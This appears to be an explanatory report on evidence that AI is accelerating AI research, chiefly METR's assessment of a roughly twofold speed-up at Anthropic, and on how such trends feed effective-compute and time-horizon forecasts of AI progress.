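No lab has published a randomised test of how much AI labour speeds up its research. But over the past year several labs have given all their researchers a great deal of AI labour, so outsiders can look for a change in the pace of progress. The clearest change is at Anthropic, whose models seem to have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Most of the evidence for this is secret, however, and Google DeepMind found no such change in its own data. It is also unclear how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI rather than extra computing power.

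### Surveys and lines of code

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees in its research teams how much they produced with its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI at all. The median answer was about 4 times as much, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged 8 times as much code a day as they had in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their quality.

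METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its own survey, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI made them about 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed and value can differ because AI often helps most with tasks that weren't worth much time without it.

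A controlled trial would be more reliable than a survey, but trials have become hard to run. METR (2026) tried to compare developers' speed with and without AI, but a growing number refused to take part because they didn't want to work without it. Those who refused were probably the people AI helps most, so the trial understates the speed-up. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any single task took.

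In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff do everything four times as fast. He expected AI to speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then tried to measure the pace of progress directly. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on training compute, staffing, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

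The main measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025. The table gives the later rate as a multiple of the earlier one. The estimate without the newest internal models comes from Mowshowitz, and the other figures come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

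| Estimate | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the AECI | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1–2.9× |
| Without the newest internal models | about 1.7× |
| With models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not be a surprise |

In one year, Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in 1.9 years at the earlier rate. This applies only to the kind of well-specified tasks that benchmarks measure, and METR is unsure how well the result carries over to messier work. Anthropic's models also now score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure.

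METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the rate is 1.9 times what it was, AI would account for the rise from about 1.2 times to 1.9 times. METR thinks other factors contributed to the acceleration of late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI systems can't yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training on their own, although researchers described "signs of life". So the gain so far comes mainly from people working with AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

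The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". They cover the reasons for the 80% figure and Anthropic's estimates of its own algorithmic progress, which would be better evidence than any index of benchmark scores. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

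Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models for the work. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. None of this is a strong reason to distrust the estimate, but readers have to rely on METR's word for more of it than they should.

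Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In a document published in August, the company said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version had a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private version's numbers that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

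### The sceptical case

METR gets 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, the lowest single figure in the table apart from the bottom of the range. It gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is only catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so 1.9 could still be right.

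Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, questioned Anthropic's index after it showed a very large jump for Mythos Preview, released in spring 2026. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's independent ones. Naam used Claude Opus to convert the model's score to the scale of Epoch AI's public index. This is a sensible check, because a real jump in ability should appear on both scales. But the conversion depends on how closely the two indexes agree for models scored on both, and converting one model's score can't establish whether the trend has changed.

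*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also suggests that Mythos Preview may have been a bigger model. Leaked information placed it in a new tier above Anthropic's Opus models. If Anthropic trained it with unusually large amounts of compute, the jump would be temporary, and later models would return to a slower pace. The public data fit this explanation fairly well. Mowshowitz, who believes the acceleration is real, concedes that the released models alone could be read as showing a single step at Mythos, with no change in pace before or after. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern. METR saw Anthropic's figures for training compute and ruled out the explanation. Outsiders can't repeat that check, but it is still a good reason to give the explanation less weight.

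New methods are another possible cause of faster progress. Epoch AI tested four measures of AI capability for a change in pace and found that three had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. Human researchers invented reasoning training, so progress can speed up without help from AI. METR thinks other factors mattered in late 2025, and new methods could have been among them.

Revenue at the leading AI companies has been growing faster, but this is weak evidence that research has sped up. Excluding Google's Gemini, their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and early in 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total increased.

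### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of 2. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

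1. Models improve through better algorithms and larger training runs, and faster researchers affect only the algorithms. If algorithms normally account for two thirds of progress, they have to improve (2 − 1/3) / (2/3), or 2.5, times as fast for the total to double. If they account for half, the figure is 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
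2. Better algorithms take experiments as well as labour. In a Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights, and with no extra compute for experiments, progress grows with the square root of labour. Speeding it up by a factor of 2 to 3 therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The number of human researchers grows no faster than before, so AI has to help more and more just to keep up the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the labour speed-up might have to be about 10-fold.

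Like Greenblatt, Cotra means the same people working ten times as fast, not ten times as many people.

The third step could easily be larger than Cotra assumes. For example, if r is 1.5, no work is duplicated, algorithms used to become 3 times as efficient each year, and the speed-up is 2.5, then after four months the algorithms would be 1.7 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. Ideas would be about 1.4 times as hard to find, so research input would have to be 3.6 times its normal level instead of 2.5 to maintain the speed-up. That would take 13 times the labour rather than 6.

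The starting figure matters even more. The next table repeats the first two steps for some of METR's estimates, assuming that algorithms normally account for two thirds of progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up of algorithms | Speed-up of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| 1.5× | 1.8× | 3.1× |
| 1.9× | 2.4× | 5.5× |
| 2.8× | 3.7× | 14× |

So if the figure for all developers is right, AI may have made researchers less than 3 times as fast, which is in line with METR's survey. Cotra notes that a 10-fold speed-up agrees surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who now put theirs at about 12-fold, but such reports have been so unreliable that this is only weak support. Thomas Kwa's lower guess is that researchers 3.5 times as productive would double the pace of R&D. It covers R&D alone and leaves out the first and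 third of Cotra's steps, so the two guesses differ less than they appear to.

The second step also assumes that labour can substitute for compute fairly well. If the elasticity of substitution between them were 0.67 instead of 1, a 2.5-fold speed-up of algorithms would take 14 times the labour. At 0.5, no amount of labour could make progress more than twice as fast. If METR's estimate is right, either labour and compute are not such strong complements or Anthropic also gave its researchers more compute.

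### More chips for faster researchers

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic gave its researchers more chips for experiments. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so each of these chips is worth more to the company, which gives it a strong reason to get more. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that doesn't include the compute used for experiments.

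Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula for the rate of algorithmic progress, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, 10 times the labour makes algorithms improve 3.5 times as fast. But a lab that can get chips at a constant price should also increase its compute 10 times, to restore the original ratio of compute to labour, and progress would then be 10 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%.

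Applied to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI, this split gives:

- AI labour: 0.55 × 80% = 44%
- extra experiment compute: 0.45 × 80% = 36%
- everything else: 20%

It also weakens the case for Cotra's tenfold figure. If compute grows in step with labour, making researchers only 2.5 times as fast would be enough to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

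The interviews offer some support. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes an Anthropic employee as saying that researchers can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. Another employee said the limits were now ideas and compute, no longer code.

The most doubtful assumption is that chips have a constant price. To get more chips for experiments, Anthropic has to take them from its customers or its training runs, or outbid other companies, so each additional chip probably costs more than the last. If the cost of an extra chip rises 2.5-fold with every doubling of experiment compute, tenfold labour would justify only about twice the compute, and labour would account for 80% of their combined gain instead of 55%. According to Barlark, Tadepalli's own calculation gives the same threshold. Such a steep rise seems implausible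 for chips that a lab rents on the market, but less so for chips that would otherwise serve paying customers at a company whose revenue has grown 14-fold in a year.

Another assumption is that Anthropic could move its chips quickly. For labour to account for 80% of the combined gain, the company must have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment (on a logarithmic scale). Tadepalli finds this hard to believe after a whole year, since dividing up compute is one of the main decisions a lab makes. But the help from AI has grown quickly during 2026, and labs sign contracts for chips long before they get them, so Anthropic's adjustment may have lagged all year.

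The weights are better supported. AI's share of the acceleration would drop further, to 27%, with the exponent of one third that Ho and Whitfill inferred from labs' budgets.

The most important missing number is how fast Anthropic's experiment compute has grown since October 2025. It was already growing before then, so it can explain an acceleration only if it has grown faster since. Anthropic's total spending on computing was running at about $22 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, three times the amount for 2025. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that went to experiments, or how much research computing would have grown without AI.

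The two views can also be reconciled more simply if Anthropic bought more chips only because AI had made its researchers faster. In that case, AI also caused the acceleration that came from the extra chips, and METR may have counted it that way. Tadepalli allows for this. Whether to credit AI with the gain from extra chips depends on the question. A software intelligence explosion would require AI to speed up research with a fixed number of chips, so that gain should be left out. It should also be left out when asking whether limits on labs' research computing would slow progress, because such limits would remove it.

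### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The cause of the acceleration also matters under Anthropic's own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what its models can do, has included a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" since July 2026. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic reaches the threshold when two things are true:

1. Overall capabilities progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, or the company expects this to happen.
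2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic said in its filing for a share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

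METR's figures don't show whether Anthropic has met either condition. The central estimate is almost exactly at the cutoff, and it compares recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which may be lower than the fastest sustained rate before AI began helping. If Tadepalli is right, extra compute explains more than a third of the acceleration, but "plausibly" is a weak enough word that the second condition may still be met.

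### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI but less about whether its models are improving faster. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably speed up less than coding and experimentation, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

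A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026), tracks the number of experiments, an internal version of the ECI, and how often agents succeed alone. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

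Such unevenness limits the overall speed-up. If a researcher's job consisted of equally long tasks and agents did 46% of them without taking any of the researcher's time, the researcher would get through 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as much work. Agents also help with tasks they can't finish alone, which would raise the figure, but checking their work takes time, which would lower it. Agents are also expensive, with the heaviest users at OpenAI running up bills of as much as $23,000 a day, or nearly $6 million over 250 working days.

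Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

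But in an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building newer models a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend, but the two statements may not conflict. AI could let a lab release models more often without making them improve faster over a whole year, or the speedup could be too recent to show in the trend.

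DeepMind's result makes it less likely that AI has already doubled the pace of progress everywhere, but it doesn't rule out a doubling at Anthropic. METR's estimate of a 1.4-fold speedup across all developers is what one would expect if some labs had sped up much more than others.

### Discoveries outside the labs

If AI makes research on algorithms much faster, public records of algorithmic progress might also show it. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush plotted discoveries in three areas over time and checked whether the pace had changed around January 2026.

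Work had sped up most in computer security. The developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the number rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics had probably sped up too, though Cunningham and Rush found this harder to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers doubled between January and July 2026, but that count doesn't show how good the papers were.

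In the third area, algorithms, they saw no clear acceleration. They used seven series, among them two contests that resemble AI research on a very small scale:

- In the NanoGPT contest, people compete to train a small language model to a set loss in the least time on fixed hardware. AI had made five credited contributions, which added up to a fairly small part of the total improvement. Records had fallen regularly since September 2025 after a slow eight months, possibly with some help from AI that nobody credited.
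- In a similar contest for image recognition, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%. That is a good result but not unusual by the contest's past standards.

The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and only one of its changes credited a language model.

One of the seven series, the exponent of matrix multiplication, has since fallen sharply. The exponent sets how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, and mathematicians had spent 34 years lowering it from 2.3755 to 2.3713. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it published a proof that no method can do better, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The drop to 2.25 is about 29 times the reduction of the previous 34 years. The new method may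 not make AI cheaper to train, because earlier methods with low exponents saved work only on matrices far larger than those neural networks use.

The other series show no acceleration, which is puzzling because AI systems have done very well on individual optimisation problems. Cunningham and Rush suggest that people may have spent much more on AI for finding vulnerabilities, or that AI may be better suited to that work. Labs may also keep their best algorithms to themselves. At least one lab, Anthropic, has made its public models less useful for this kind of research by limiting how much Claude Fable 5 will help with requests aimed at building frontier language models.

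The gains labs have announced are useful but modest. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better programs, sped up one operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran a training process that made generating tokens over 15% more efficient. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, a lab needs about eight gains of 15% a year to match that pace, or about 110 gains of 1%.

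## How these trends enter forecasts of AI progress

Many forecasts extrapolate effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. A forecaster's view of why algorithms improve therefore shifts the predicted date, sometimes by more than a decade.

### From growth rates to a date

Genewein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, give a simple version of the method:

1. The computing power that a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold a year.
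2. Investment in computing hardware grows 2.5-fold a year. Together with cheaper computing, this makes 3.75-fold growth, close to the 4-fold growth of the largest training runs.
3. Algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year.
4. The three rates multiply to 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10 to be cautious.

If effective compute grows 10-fold each year, it will be 1,000 times larger after three years and 10 billion times larger after ten. Genewein and colleagues think the trends might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade. They warn that each rate is uncertain and that the errors compound.

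To put a date on a particular capability, a forecaster also needs a target:

years = ln(target / today's effective compute) / ln(annual growth)

At a growth rate of 11.25 times a year, a thousandfold gain takes 2.9 years. The same gain takes 1.9 years if algorithms improve 10-fold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, and 3.4 years if they improve only 2-fold.

The level of capability that a forecast sets as its target is much harder to estimate than the growth rate. Tom Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold rise in effective compute adds about 15 points on the ECI, roughly the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. But nobody knows how many points an AI system needs to do a scientist's job. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capabilities grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between when effective compute grows exponentially.

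Forecasts are more reliable for the cost of things AI can already do. Even if investment stopped growing, cheaper chips and better algorithms would cut the computing cost of a given task at least 4-fold a year. At a 4-fold annual decline, a task that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. But this is progress in matching existing capabilities, and the best models could improve much more slowly.

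### Biological anchors

The most influential forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, written for the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra, who now works at METR, wanted to know when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The method had four steps:

1. Estimate the compute that training such a system would take with the algorithms of 2020, using comparisons with biology. The lowest anchor was the computation a human brain does by adulthood, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the highest was the computation in all of evolution, about 10⁴¹.
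2. Reduce the requirement each year as algorithms improve.
3. Estimate how much compute a developer could afford each year, given the price of chips and the willingness to spend.
4. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount, and average over the anchors.

The median was about 2050.

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit. That was slower than the halving every 16 months that Hernandez and Brown had found for image recognition, and much slower than most later estimates for language models. Halving every two and a half years cuts the compute required about 4,100-fold between 2020 and 2050. If it fell by a factor of 3 each year, the same reduction would take 7.6 years.

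The date would move by only part of the difference, because chips and spending also have to grow. As a rough illustration, suppose that the compute a developer can afford grows 1.9-fold a year, about the average that Cotra's other assumptions imply over those 30 years. Raising the slow rate of algorithmic progress to threefold a year then moves the date from 2050 to 2036. This ignores Cotra's limit on total algorithmic progress, which would make the date somewhat later.

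In 2022 Cotra brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward to about 2040. Her lowest and highest anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude, which is still a bigger source of uncertainty than algorithmic progress. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times as much compute as the lowest anchor, but it has not transformed the world.

### How long investment can keep growing

Of the three factors in the calculation by Genewein and colleagues, 2.5-fold annual growth in investment is the least likely to last. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to $740 billion in 2026. If that grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about $29 trillion in 2030, close to the annual output of the United States. Growth is already slower, since the four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), which makes the 2026 increase about 1.8-fold. If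 investment grew 1.8-fold a year, effective compute would grow 8.1-fold a year instead of 11.25-fold.

Finance is the nearest limit, since these companies are close to spending more than their operations bring in. Investors may be willing to cover the gap for a few years if revenue keeps rising, but they would probably want profits well before spending reached the trillions.

The supply of power connections and chips also limits how much computing money can buy. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use by 2030, to 1,000 terawatt-hours. It also describes delays in connecting sites to the grid and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Doubling in five years means growth of about 15% a year, so most of the growth in computing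 would have to come from more efficient chips.

Training compute will also grow more slowly once labs stop lengthening their training runs, which Epoch AI expects around 2027.

Bengio and colleagues think AI progress through 2030 could plausibly slow because of bottlenecks in data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research.

### The same slowdown under rival explanations

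If investment stopped growing, training compute would rise only because chips get cheaper, and its growth would slow from 4-fold to 1.5-fold a year. The effect on effective compute would depend on why algorithms improve.

If training compute grows 1.5-fold a year instead of 4-fold, and algorithms still improve 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 1.5 × 3, or 4.5-fold, a year. At the other extreme, if all the measured progress in algorithms comes from larger training runs, 4-fold growth in compute produces 3-fold growth in efficiency, so efficiency rises as compute to the power ln 3 / ln 4, or 0.79. Compute growth of 1.5-fold then improves algorithms by 1.5^0.79, or 1.4-fold, and effective compute grows about 2.1-fold a year.

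The table adds two intermediate cases. In one, half of algorithmic progress (on a logarithmic scale) depends on larger training runs. In the other, progress depends on research, the returns to research are 1, and growth in research input also slows from 3-fold to 1.5-fold. All the numbers are illustrative.

| What drives algorithms | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years to a thousandfold gain |
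|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 3× | 12× | 2.8 |
| Something unaffected by the slowdown | 3× | 4.5× | 4.6 |
| Half larger training runs, half unaffected | 2.0× | 3.1× | 6.2 |
| Research, which slows too | 1.5× | 2.25× | 8.5 |
| Larger training runs alone | 1.4× | 2.1× | 9.5 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted slopes imply an exponent of about 0.35 for a lab that keeps the same design and only increases its compute. That exponent would explain a little under half of threefold annual progress, close to the middle row.

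The 4.6-year case looks too optimistic for a different reason. If investors stopped increasing their spending, labs would have less money for researchers and experiments as well as for training runs. Progress wouldn't slow at once, because ideas take time to reach finished models, and AI labour might make up some of the loss. But on the research view, algorithms wouldn't necessarily keep improving at the old rate.

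The data view doesn't correspond to a single row because some ways of improving data take much more compute than others. A lab can filter a fixed collection of text more carefully without much extra compute, but generating synthetic data or running reinforcement-learning environments takes a lot. The more that data depends on these compute-heavy methods, the more the data view resembles the scale view in this example.

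### Extrapolating the time horizon

Some forecasters extrapolate a measure of ability over time instead of modelling the inputs. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that models can complete. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models could reach a time horizon of 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

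Going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings. That would happen in autumn 2028 if each doubling took 3.6 months, or in spring 2030 at the long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days.

The simple extrapolation implicitly assumes that training compute will keep growing and algorithms will keep improving as before. Tadepalli attributed 46% of the growth in the time horizon to better software and the rest to more training compute. If compute growth fell from 4-fold to 1.5-fold a year and software kept improving as before, the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 to about 5.8 months, and the time horizon would not reach 2,000 hours until late 2029. If software progress slowed too, reaching that mark would take even longer.

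In early 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* noted that time horizons were growing about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of spending on compute. That slowdown hasn't appeared yet, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still about 10-fold growth a year.

The doubling time of METR's time horizon is fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But at the current pace that is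 only about four months of progress, so it makes little difference to a forecast. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time.

A more worrying problem is that time horizons may not transfer to real work. A model with an eight-hour horizon can't do eight hours of a typical professional's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its tasks are self-contained, have clear criteria for success, and resemble work for a new hire or contractor more than work for someone who knows the project.

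METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI also warns that the acceleration it found in other measures was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers automatically.

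In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data on the tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If those ratios stayed constant, they would delay a forecast by only about a year and a half, because they amount to about five doublings, which take 18 months. But Naam argues that the gap has been widening. In that case, horizons on real work are growing more slowly than the extrapolations, and shifting the forecast by a fixed amount won't correct it.

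### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts when AI could replace human programmers at a leading company by estimating how much effective compute that would take. It originally based this estimate on METR's time horizon. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead) described "huge weaknesses" in this approach. Nobody knows which horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. Forecasters also disagree about whether horizons grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and their different answers can lead to very different dates.

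They therefore added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on company revenue and one based on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, which they prefer, they subtract 1 from the speed-up, estimate how quickly the result doubles, and extrapolate to the level at which AI could replace the programmers.

Every 2026 update to the AI Futures Project's forecasts has brought the dates forward, although in February Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised that figure to 75%. They also expected growth in training compute and the research workforce to slow. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because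 of a shorter assumed doubling time for the time horizon.

The largest change came in November, after METR's assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that assessment in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI alone had made progress there 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November.

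They now focus on the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than swap its AI for a team of the best human researchers in the world. Several methods give dates for it:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7× estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of skill at choosing research | July or September 2027 |
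| Speed-up of research for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Speed-up reported by staff | mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now think this kind of AI will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The methods agree fairly well, but several depend on recent data from Anthropic, so they aren't independent. METR's assessment influenced the forecasts most, though its evidence is redacted and its margin of error is wide.

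The forecast also depends on what caused the acceleration. If AI labour accounts for only 44% of it, as Tadepalli calculated, that labour alone gives a speed-up of 2^0.44, or 1.4-fold. This is still well above what most people expected a year ago, but it would weaken the case for a self-sustaining acceleration with a fixed supply of chips. Lifland and colleagues describe their attempt to explain why their model was wrong as highly preliminary.

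### Panels of experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute asks people for dates instead of calculating them. In April and May 2026, it asked experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports median answers of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AI reaches that level this century.

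These dates differ from the AI Futures Project's by more than 20 years, partly because the forecasts answer different questions. A company could automate its own research long before AI beat good lawyers, teachers and managers at every part of their jobs. The panels also answered six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic. But the gap is too large for either reason to explain fully. Lifland and colleagues expect automated research to improve AI very quickly at everything else, while the typical panel member evidently doesn't.

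A group's median forecast also doesn't show the assumptions behind each member's answer. Two members might both answer 2050, one because they expect investment to collapse and the other because they expect it to continue with poor returns. If investment then kept growing for five years, only the first would have a clear reason to choose an earlier date.

### Seven models with both measurements

Effective-compute forecasts need data that connect compute to capability, and very little is available. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record up to August 12, 2026 for 62 selected AI systems and found that only seven had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon.

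The missing figures follow a pattern. All 35 open-weight models had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one from 2026. A forecaster who treats the missing figures as random is assuming that what labs choose to disclose is unrelated to how their models improve.

Costa also tested the effect of replacing one benchmark with another. Seven models had scores on both the old and new versions of METR's time horizon. On a logarithmic scale, the line relating new scores to old ones had a slope of 1.2, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. One doubling on the old version therefore corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so the same models seemed to improve faster after the change. METR attributes the faster trend mainly to a slightly different mix of tasks. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January version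 had human timings, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

With so few models in common, such a comparison can reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more. To detect a distortion of 10%, researchers would need scores for roughly 23 to 31 models on both versions.

The data also come from few sources. METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) in Costa's record, so any mistake in its tasks or methods would affect most of them at once. Costa chose the results to connect compute with time horizons, so the record leans towards METR and its percentages don't describe AI evaluation as a whole. This caveat applies less to the seven-model overlap, which is exactly the data a forecast of this kind would use.

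Costa doesn't conclude that forecasting is impossible. A better record would include tests of the same models on old and new versions of a benchmark, the amount of computing each model used to answer, and measurements from several independent groups.

### Compute thresholds and their alternatives

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need special oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2025 California law sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Compute is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

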